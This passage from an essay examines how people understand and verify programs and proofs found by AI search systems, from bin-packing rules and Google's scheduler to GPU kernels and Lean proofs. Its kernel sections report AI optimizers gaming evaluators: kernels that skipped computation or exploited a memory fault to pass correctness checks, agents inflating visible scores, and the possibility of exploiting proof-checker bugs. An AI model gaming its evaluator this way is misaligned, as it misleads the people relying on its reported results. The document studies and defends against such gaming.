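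Herrmann and Pallez write that at this line they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone, and they ran experiments from there on. From the formula, c14 seemed to favor emptier bins, so they compared it with WorstFit, which puts each item in the bin with the most free space. They ran both rules on 50,000 items and compared the decisions one by one. When both rules used a bin that already held something, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used one already in use.

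They then found that WorstFit would usually have left less than about 20 units of space in those cases. So c14 roughly takes a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise uses WorstFit if the gap would be more than 20, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say that c14 departs from this description by more than a negligible amount, which isn't surprising given what reordering the bins can do.

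This took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, and the paper reports only the ones that worked. A rule from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, was somewhat easier to understand because it doesn't use neighboring bins, but its mix of exponentials and square roots was still mostly hard to explain.

### The two-parameter rule

Both c12 and c14 seem to use the same idea. Close a bin only when the fit is tight, and otherwise leave enough room for another item. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

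1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, use the best-fitting one.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins where the gap would be at least about b, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For the problems c12 was evolved on, the best settings were a = 5 and b = 24, with FirstFit in the second step. This rule beat c12 by 0.71% and BestFit by 2.71% on average. For c14's problems, the best settings were a = 1 and b = 21, with WorstFit, and the rule beat c14 by 0.12% and BestFit by 3.39%. Many nearby settings did about as well. FunSearch had therefore already found most of the available improvement, particularly for c14, and people mainly added an explanation for it.

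Knowing why the idea worked made it easier to apply to other distributions. Herrmann and Pallez tried their rule on other uniform and Weibull distributions, some with different bin capacities, and chose a and b separately for each one. The best version of their rule beat every standard and evolved rule they tested. c14 did so badly on one of the new distributions that its results didn't fit on the chart.

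That comparison is a little unfair, because FunSearch had fitted c12 and c14 to one distribution each, and nobody evolved programs for the new distributions. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their own rule is just as specialized once a and b are fixed. But they could retune it in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch would need a new run.

The explanation also lets us predict where the rule will fail. The rule needs a long sequence and few small items to work well. If every item is smaller than b, it keeps opening new bins while the old ones still have almost b units free. With a capacity of 150 and b = 24, it could use up to 19% more bins than the best possible packing. A similar prediction would be hard to make from c14's formula alone.

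### Was the code any help?

Herrmann and Pallez seem right that they had to study c14 like a black box. They could have compared its decisions with WorstFit's without seeing any code, although they got the idea for that comparison from the formula.

Yet in the same paper, people recover an idea from evolved programs and improve on it, which nobody has done for Chenna's amplifiers. Herrmann and Pallez also seem to understate how much can be learned from reading the code. They write that the patterns they identified are not explicit in the evolved rules and emerged from studying how the rules behave. That fits c14, but the numbers 7 and 21 are both in c12's code, and the two-parameter rule began as a version of c12 with those numbers turned into parameters.

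Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them find it, because researchers normally can't be sure there is anything to find. They regard this as "informed exploration" and not as an insight from the language model. If it did help, that would still be a real contribution. They found no earlier work on these exact distributions, so there is no way to tell how quickly people would have found the rule if somebody had asked them for one.

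By October 2025, almost two years after publication, 744 papers had cited Romera-Paredes and colleagues, and 91 of those mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved rules. Researchers had evolved new rules or measured how well the old ones performed, but apparently nobody had worked out why they did well. The explanation seems to have taken this long mainly because few people spent time on it. The rule comes down to two numbers, which suggests that this problem was fairly easy, so harder ones may be different.

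### Following and steering the search

Herrmann and Pallez studied finished programs. Another approach is to help people follow the search as it runs. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight engineers and graduate students who were using an existing tool to explore an evolved population of about 50 programs. The participants complained of too much information and too little sense of the ideas behind the programs. One expert who worked with the research team had been pasting code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

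EvoMaestro shows the population as a tree, groups programs with similar strategies, and has a language model explain the code. Users can suggest a change in plain English, merge two programs, or stop one from having more descendants. They can also pause the search or advance it one program at a time.

Twelve people tried EvoMaestro and the older tool for 25 minutes each. They had to pick out promising programs, describe the main strategies and look for programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. On a seven-point scale, they rated EvoMaestro 6.20 on average for understandability and the older tool 4.65. Their median rating for a combined measure of mental workload, frustration and four similar factors was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with the older tool.

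These results show that people felt they understood more. Liang and colleagues report ratings and comments, but not whether participants described the strategies correctly or found the exploits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* compared explanation methods and found that people's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. Liang and colleagues also didn't test whether people who steer the search end up with better programs.

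A longer demonstration suggests what steering can add. A co-author spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving programs to route traffic in a large computing cluster. After the first 92 programs, he noticed that the leading ones used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, and the best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that line of work with a different strategy brought it to 45,000, and the final best was 45,800. The intervention was sensible, and he could make it because he understood a pattern across the programs that he couldn't have seen from any single score. But there was no second run without him, so the automatic search might have done as well on its own.

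He was working with about 200 programs, while FunSearch's results took around a million samples. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the interface would work even for thousands of programs. They also warn that the generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that users may miss the errors outside their own field.

### Searching with reasons

*Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) changes the search method by using language-model agents that form hypotheses, run experiments and analyze the results before they change the code. This makes the system closer to a research agent than to FunSearch, though people still set the goal and supply the simulator.

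In the main test, Glia had to decide which of several graphics processors should handle each request to a language model. It first made small changes to a standard rule, which didn't help. It then added measurements to the simulator and found that 26% of requests were being evicted and restarted. The processor reserves memory as an answer grows, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If memory runs out, the processor evicts the newest request, which loses all its progress.

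Glia's solution was to hold requests back unless a processor had memory to spare. The first version nearly eliminated restarts, but requests averaged over 50 seconds, compared with 40 under the standard rule, because too many were waiting. Tuning two numbers cut the average to just above 30 seconds. Glia then added an earlier idea, serving the shortest prompts first, and the average fell below 23. This took 20 simulations and under two hours, whereas a human expert had needed over 100 simulations and more than two weeks to reach similar insights.

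Glia also did better than evolutionary search. With 100 simulations each, its best versions found rules with average response times 1.3 times lower than FunSearch's and 1.6 times lower than OpenEvolve's. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the FunSearch successor that Google has used on its own computing systems. Glia's rule also beat the standard ones on four real processors.

The final rule is easy to state: leave some memory free and take short prompts first. Hamadanian and colleagues call it interpretable and contrast it with a FunSearch program full of thresholds and weights. It is probably much easier to understand than c14. But this is their own judgment, and they report no test of whether other engineers could predict what either program would do. The experiments partly support the explanation, since they show that restarts waste time and that avoiding them too strictly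 also hurts performance. They also suggest, as Hamadanian and colleagues mention, that the rule helps less when memory is plentiful and the sequences are short.

It is less clear that writing down hypotheses makes such a search work. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, and then compare the result with its prediction. The agent's program for finding recurring patterns in DNA scored 0.842 on average, against 0.803 for a standard tool, and ran eleven times faster. Smith then ran a preregistered test that removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

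Seven of the ten versions he tested failed to beat a much simpler method, which generated separate programs with the same model and selected among them. The full procedure did worse than this blind sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). A bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt did best.

Smith's results concern one kind of problem, and investigation may matter more in Glia's task, since its agents discovered the restarts by taking new measurements. Hamadanian and colleagues also asked models directly for 100 routing programs, and none matched the human expert's. But Smith's experiment is a good reason not to treat an agent's stated hypothesis as the explanation of its success. The DNA program came with a complete log of hypotheses, predictions and results, but finding a program that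 good apparently didn't require the procedure that produced the log.

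## Google's scheduler and GPU kernels

Google's data centers run code produced by AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop similar to FunSearch's that can rewrite whole files, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, instead of one short function, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. An engineer marks which parts of the program may change and writes the function that scores it. AlphaEvolve is a narrow optimizer, although Google calls it an agent, because people still decide what counts as better.

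### A scheduling rule that fits in a few lines

A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded. Assigning the jobs is a version of online bin packing in which every bin has two capacities.

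AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores each machine for a waiting job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score gives a machine higher priority.

This rule is much easier to work out than c14, the FunSearch rule that Herrmann and Pallez had to study by experiment. The last two terms add up to 2 when c equals m, and to more than 2 otherwise. When c equals m, the job takes the same share of both resources, so the machine's remaining free resources keep the same proportions. The first two terms are small when the machine has plenty of room. The rule therefore favors machines whose free resources match the job's proportions and, among good matches, the emptier ones.

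Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory:

| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 32 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |

The job goes to the second machine. On the third, it would leave 36 processors with only 16 GB between them, and many of those processors would probably be stranded. Balance also counts for more than empty space. A perfectly matched machine scores at least −4 even if the job fills it, while a machine where one share is four times the other always scores below −4.

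It's harder to see why the rule should prefer emptier machines, since BestFit, the standard bin-packing rule, prefers fuller ones. Novikov and colleagues say the new rule suits Google's workloads, but they don't report what happens if someone removes a term. An engineer can predict what the rule will do with any job and still not know why it beats the rule it replaced.

Google had other grounds for trusting the scheduling rule. The search evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so they installed it across all of Google's data centers and measured the effect there. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's May 2025 announcement, says the rule had already been in production for over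 a year.

The engineers had also limited the damage a bad rule could do. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved function only ranks them. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues say the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. With this rule, if Borg assigns a job to an unexpected machine, an engineer can enter the job's numbers into the formula and see why, which nobody can do by hand with a large network.

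But this is Google's own account of how interpretable the code is, and it covers one very short function from an early version of AlphaEvolve. Google has not published a test of whether engineers can predict what the longer programs do.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the contrary claim in *ResearchEVO* that AlphaEvolve and similar systems "discover without explaining", because the output is code with no account of why it works. Both claims seem to be right about the scheduler, since Google means that its engineers can follow the rule, while the ResearchEVO team means that nobody has explained why it succeeds.

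ResearchEVO's remedy is to have a language model explain the winning program after the search ends. The system looks up related literature, runs further experiments on the program and writes a paper about it. The team reports that its two test papers contained no invented citations, but a paper can cite real work and still be wrong about why a program does well. The risk seems fairly high here, because the writing stage looks for the best story about a program that has already won, and a language model judges the story.

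### Tiles, attention and a circuit

AlphaEvolve's other production results differ in how closely people had to look at the code. One involves a kernel, a low-level program that performs computations such as matrix multiplication on a specialized chip. The chip can't hold a large matrix in its fast memory, so the kernel cuts the work into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and many details of the compiler. Engineers either search for a good size whenever the shape changes or write a general rule by hand, which is difficult.

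AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule, using running times measured on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, then used half for the search and the other half for testing. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days. Novikov and colleagues say it would previously have taken engineers several months, though Google DeepMind's announcement says weeks. As with the scheduler, there was little risk of wrong answers, because the rule chooses tile sizes and doesn't change the multiplication itself.

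The attention result needed more care because a bad edit could change the answer. Attention is the central computation in most language models, and AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-generated code for it, which engineers use for debugging and don't normally edit. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs ran 15% faster.

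AlphaEvolve also suggested a change to an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. It wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use themselves, and the change only removed some unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers checked that the circuit still worked and put it into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues add a detail missing from the announcement, which is that ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

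A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. It had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, and had cut the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says in the same report that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next TPU. The report doesn't describe this circuit. The designers may have come to understand it, or they may only have verified that it works.

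### How a GPU kernel gets its score

Outside Google, most kernel work is for graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations at once. Programmers usually write in PyTorch, a library that comes with good kernels for common operations. A custom kernel can be faster, for instance by combining several operations so that it accesses memory less often. Few people can write one well, and few can read one easily because much of the code manages memory and divides up the work instead of doing the mathematics. All this makes kernels an obvious target for automated search.

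The usual test is *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 PyTorch programs to replace with faster kernels. The evaluator runs the original and the new kernel on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also times them:

speedup = PyTorch's time / the kernel's time

The main score, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. For example, fast_1 is the fraction of tasks on which the kernel is correct and faster than PyTorch.

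This evaluation can go wrong in several ways. Computers round their results, and two correct kernels may round differently, so the evaluator has to allow small differences. If it allows too much, wrong kernels pass. With only five inputs, it may also miss errors. Accurate timing is tricky because the GPU works separately from the processor that gives it instructions. A search that tries thousands of kernels and keeps the fastest will probably run into these problems, though a human programmer who wants a working kernel might never encounter any of them.

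### The AI CUDA Engineer

The startup Sakana AI announced a system for this task on February 20, 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate the PyTorch program into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs, and then evolve the result to run faster. The system shows the models earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, with measurements of where the kernels spend their running time. It archives good kernels and uses them as examples for later tasks.

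Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 overall. The few kernels that were over 50 times faster attracted most of the attention, as the headline *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) suggests. Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, meaning that their outputs had matched PyTorch's closely enough.

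The kernels were public, and one user who ran them measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana then published a correction, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, explaining that the search had found weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks and a memory fault in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let kernels avoid the correctness check. That week, the newsletter Import AI (2025) remarked that the system had in effect marked its own homework. Sakana apologized, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised to revise the paper.

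Sakana's researchers could have caught this without reading 17,000 kernels. A fiftyfold speedup over a widely used library is surprising enough that somebody should check the kernel behind it. The outsiders seem to have done that, and it took them a few days.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. They ran a newer version of their optimizer on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the flawed tasks. Their lists of flawed tasks have 88 entries, close to half of the set.

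In most of the 88 flawed tasks, the PyTorch program did needless work. A kernel could run faster without cheating, but its speedup is weak evidence of how much faster the optimizer could make well-written code. The original paper used one of these tasks, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, as an example of a speedup of at least 50 times. The revised paper lists it as flawed because the reference code was so inefficient. In other tasks, the output was always close to zero or barely depended on the input, so a kernel could pass without doing much of the computation.

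The new evaluator tests each kernel with several inputs and starting values and measures time in more than one way. The team also tried the finished kernels on input shapes other than the one the evaluator had timed during the search, and found that some were fast only on that one. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed on the other shapes, while one for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

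### Hardening the tests

KernelBench's developers, at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, were also making repairs. Their *KernelBench v0.1* lists the faults they had seen most often. Some kernels called an existing library to do the work or did none of it, some passed because of how the evaluator compared outputs, and others benefited from timing errors. The lab also found dozens of tasks so small that most of the measured time went into starting the kernel. It enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, with one going from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had thrown out 43 of the tasks. The lab instead repaired faulty tasks where it could and replaced the others.

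The lab's most useful suggestion is to compare each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format, so the job takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so it doesn't raise the minimum. If a kernel finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. A person can reach this conclusion without reading the kernel or knowing which part of the evaluator failed. But the check only catches extreme cases, since a kernel can cheat and still take longer than the minimum. The lab says that people should carefully inspect anything that scores highly, even after all the automated checks.

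Nvidia built a benchmark around this idea. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) scores kernels by how much of the gap between a baseline and the hardware's limit they close. The team took 235 problems from real AI models and ran their own optimizer on them. The evaluator flagged 14.5% of the optimizer's submissions for reward hacking. The team had also run the optimizer on every candidate problem in advance and dropped any problem where it found a loophole in the wording.

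Even without any cheating, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in May 2026 and made two changes to the usual procedure. They switched on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, the baseline, which takes a single command and is something most engineers would do anyway. They also ran each kernel on hidden inputs with different values. The best model's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower on average.

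Most of that fall came from the faster PyTorch baseline. On the middle difficulty level, the baseline alone lowered the best model from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs took off only another 0.03. The hidden inputs did catch shortcuts on 11.6% of problems, including a kernel with a reported 374x speedup that skipped its computation and passed because of a property that all the standard inputs shared. The models wrote each kernel in one go, without the feedback that an optimizer gets, so these numbers don't show how well a long search would do.

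Longer searches have their own problems. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, measured what happens over 100 steps of optimization. Zhao (not the Zhao behind ResearchEVO), Srikanth and colleagues reprint this earlier study of theirs in *SpecBench* (2026). They gave three models 43 kernel tasks, with three runs for each combination of model, task and agent version. At every step, the agent proposed changes and saw how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers also put the kernels into complete AI models and measured how fast those models trained, but the agent never saw these results.

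In 73.8% of cases, the kernel beat the original when run alone but either failed in the full model or did not speed up training. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible score exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. On ten other programming problems, such as packing and scheduling, the agent improved the visible score without a real gain in 46.8% of cases. The hidden score for these problems came from a larger set of test cases.

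Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, a broader use of the term than scoring well by exploiting a fault in the evaluator. A kernel can be correct and faster but make no measurable difference to the model's running time because the model spends little time on it. Google's 23% became 1% in much the same way. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't measured what fraction of a real model's running time such kernels can affect. So 73.8% is a good estimate of how often the visible score misled people in this experiment, but it probably overstates how often the agents exploited a fault.

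The researchers also tried asking the agent to review its work for signs of reward hacking. When it did this after each new best score, the rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. When reviews were random, a 15% chance after each step lowered the rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% made no improvement, so some of the benefit may be noise. On the other programming problems, a review after each new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

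Some evidence points the other way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents rewrite the software around them, and the versions with better grades survive. Later versions did less reward hacking on kernel tasks, even though no kernel tasks had counted towards the grade. The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible, so it's hard to know whether anyone could get the same effect on purpose.

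### Knowing the evaluator instead

People who don't read the kernels have to rely on the evaluator for confidence in the results, which has the advantage of saving time. Sakana released over 17,000 kernels, and one evaluator had passed them all. An expert could study that evaluator for a month and still spend far less time than reading the kernels would take.

In practice, people have not understood their evaluators very well. KernelBench was public and its users were specialists, but METR found dozens of bad tasks, the Stanford lab found timing problems, Sakana's search found a hole in Sakana's own code, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still showing that the baseline was too slow. People found most of these problems after running a search and wondering about the results. Similarly, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics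 spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They seem to have learned what their evaluator rewarded by watching the results.

Reading the evaluator's code may not be enough either, because the problem can be something the code doesn't check. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that an AI agent had written under careful human guidance. It passed 97.8% of tests of individual language features but only 83.3% of a larger hidden set. Nearly all the extra failures came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The test suite used in its development had only checked that valid programs ran properly, so a person could have read every test, found each one correct, and still missed the problem.

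Google's scheduler was in a better position, partly because people could read the rule. The engineers had also restricted what the search could change, and they measured the result in the data centers as well as in the simulator. If the simulator had been wrong about the 0.7%, they would have had a good chance of noticing, whatever the cause of the error. For kernels, people can check results against training speed in a full model and the physical limits of the chip. But they have to keep at least one such measurement out of the search, because once the optimizer starts selecting for a measurement, they need to know its faults too.

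## Mathematical constructions and proofs found by AI

A fast kernel is useful even if nobody knows why it is fast. Mathematicians usually want to understand what a search finds, because they can't infer from an unexplained example with 50 objects what happens with 51. They also have an advantage over the kernel engineers, because when a result comes with a written proof, a computer can check every step.

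### Hypercubes among permutations

Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, used AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes as large as possible in a network of permutations. A permutation is an ordering of n items, such as 0213 for the digits 0 to 3. In the network, a line joins two permutations if swapping two entries turns one into the other. A hypercube of dimension d has the structure of d independent switches, with 2^d settings and a line between any two settings that differ in one switch.

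For four digits, take the permutations whose first two places hold one digit from {0, 1} and one from {2, 3}. There are 16 of them, and four questions tell them apart:

1. Is the first pair in increasing order?
2. Is the last pair in increasing order?
3. Does 0 come before 1?
4. Does 2 come before 3?

Every combination of answers occurs exactly once, and a single swap can change any one answer without affecting the others. Swapping the first two places of 0213 gives 2013, which changes only the first answer. Swapping 0 and 1 in 0213 gives 1203, which changes only the third. So this is a hypercube of dimension 4, one more than the obvious construction gives.

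The exact problem ranks permutations by the Bruhat order, in which a swap moves a permutation up if it puts more pairs out of order. The hypercube must also include every permutation between its lowest and highest ones in this order. The 16 permutations in the example, which run from 0213 up to 3120, meet this requirement.

AlphaEvolve scored pairs of permutations by their d-invariant, which is quick to compute and equals the hypercube's dimension when the permutations between the pair form a hypercube. The best pairs the team knew scored 2n − 4 for even n, and the team wanted to know whether any pair could score higher. FunSearch had found programs that did about as well, at a cost of roughly $10. The team then gave AlphaEvolve a prompt that asked for a general construction, and averaged each program's score over every n from 10 to 50. After several hours the scores were still around 2n,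 but by the next morning they were growing faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run had evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs and cost about $70.

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes the team as having "a program that performs well but we didn't understand why". They took several days to "decompile" it. Most of the long program did nothing useful. It included a simulated annealing routine that the team believes almost never ran, and a search through many constructions that always chose the same one.

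The part that worked turned out to be simple when n is a power of 2. One end of the hypercube is the permutation made by writing each position in binary and reversing the digits. With eight items, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4, so the permutation starts 0, 4, 2, 6. The other end is the same list backwards. The hypercube's dimension is (n/2) × log₂ n, which is 32 for 16 items, compared with 28 earlier, and 5,120 for 1,024 items, compared with 2,044. No hypercube can have a dimension above n log₂ n, so this dimension is at least half the largest possible.

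With eight items, the new construction only ties with the old one, at 12. The team had already found that pair of permutations but hadn't noticed the binary pattern. AlphaEvolve gave them a program that produced the pattern at every size. Once they saw it, they could fully explain the construction, proving that it works for every power of 2 and describing exactly which permutations the hypercube contains. These permutations were already known from methods for estimating integrals by sampling. The result also gave the team a new lower bound in another area of algebra.

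The hypercube program may not be typical. Ellenberg and colleagues still have no satisfying explanation for the size of a record-breaking set that FunSearch found in eight dimensions, and they accept that one may not exist. They suspect it is no coincidence that the hypercube program was easy to interpret, worked for all sizes and improved so much on the old examples. The scoring method also makes this plausible, since a score averaged over 41 sizes favors programs with a general pattern, while a score for one size can be high by luck.

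The score still had a flaw. The team found in the logs that earlier programs had tried reversing binary digits, but the search had abandoned them because they did badly when n wasn't a power of 2. AlphaEvolve found the idea again in this case. Because the maximum never decreases as n grows, the team could have credited each program at every n with its best result for any value up to n.

### What a proof checker guarantees

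In 2026, general AI models, which were not built to search for one kind of object, began to solve famous open problems. They produced arguments, which can be persuasive but wrong. A proof checker can catch the errors. In Lean, the checker most widely used for these results, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what has already been proved.

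*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted about claimed proofs checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three, but a person has to answer the first.

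Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026 and released the proof as 175,187 Lean files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, two of them contain the whole claim, so finding out what was proved takes surprisingly little reading. The claim is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The files also contain a similar claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

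The few lines that people do have to read need careful checking. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the statement clause by clause. The claim about L-functions covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" instead of "more than 0" would make the statement false. A faulty definition that left no zeros to consider would be worse, because the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it.

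Some formal proofs also assume earlier theorems without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a project that translates research papers into Lean, reports formalizing OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 14,831 lines of code that assume two published results. The team compared both results by hand with the original papers.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. That would be reward hacking, with the kernel as the faulty evaluator. But he also observes that as of 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. Checking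 proofs with a second, independently written kernel makes such an exploit much less likely, because the same false proof would have to get past both. Compared with the GPU benchmarks, kernel checking is a very good evaluator.

### Proofs that nobody understands

A checked proof can leave people with no idea why the theorem is true, and mathematicians faced this problem long before language models. The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to thousands of cases, which a computer checked. Many mathematicians were unhappy with this proof. Williamson quotes William Thurston, who thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". A more recent computer proof, about whole-number solutions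 of a² + b² = c², takes up 200 terabytes.

Williamson thinks mathematicians mostly want understanding. Since understanding is hard to assess, for several centuries they have used proof as a substitute. This worked well because people could rarely prove something without understanding it. He expects increasingly powerful AI systems to supply proofs without understanding, and he wants mathematicians to change what they reward before that happens.

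His concern resembles the problem with AlphaChip's proxy cost, which stood in for the quality of a chip layout. But people can still work out an explanation after a computer finds a proof, as several groups did in 2026.

### The unit distance disproof

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs never grows as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements in which the number does grow that fast for some fixed ε.

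Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version the same month in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They begin with Erdős's grid, whose points can be treated as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. A set of such numbers contains many unit distances if many of the differences between them have size exactly 1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to produce suitable differences. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Those factors can be combined in exponentially many ways, which produces enough differences of size 1 to disprove the conjecture.

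The nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. The model had used many primes and balanced several quantities, but Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Worked out numerically, their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon found a much better exponent, 1.014114, which Senger (2026) had cited by 27 May in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) include improved certificates posted in June.

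Sawin also explained why people had missed the construction. In any one fixed number system, the natural calculation reproduces Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. He then tried the idea on two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about points in three dimensions. He found serious obstacles in both, and knowing where a method will probably fail is good evidence of understanding it.

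Thomas Bloom asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes". Number theory is more useful to the field than anyone suspected, but the disproof contains no new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed some.

Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the argument, says it didn't take him long to convince himself. The whole argument fits into a few pages, and Victor Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the group that studied the model's proof could have found the counterexample themselves in the same amount of time, but that nobody would have assembled them to try without that proof. Herrmann and Pallez made a similar point about bin packing, where knowing that a better rule existed may have helped.

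The mathematicians could also read the model's written reasoning, which shows that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. They couldn't tell why it had made one choice that complicated the notation. This didn't matter much, since they could replace it with a simpler choice and prove that the result still held.

### Cycle double covers and spanning trees

OpenAI's next famous proof was of the cycle double cover conjecture, versions of which mathematicians had stated since the 1970s. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a graph into more pieces. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a list of closed loops that together use each edge exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, for example, the outlines of the four faces are such loops, because each edge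 borders two faces.

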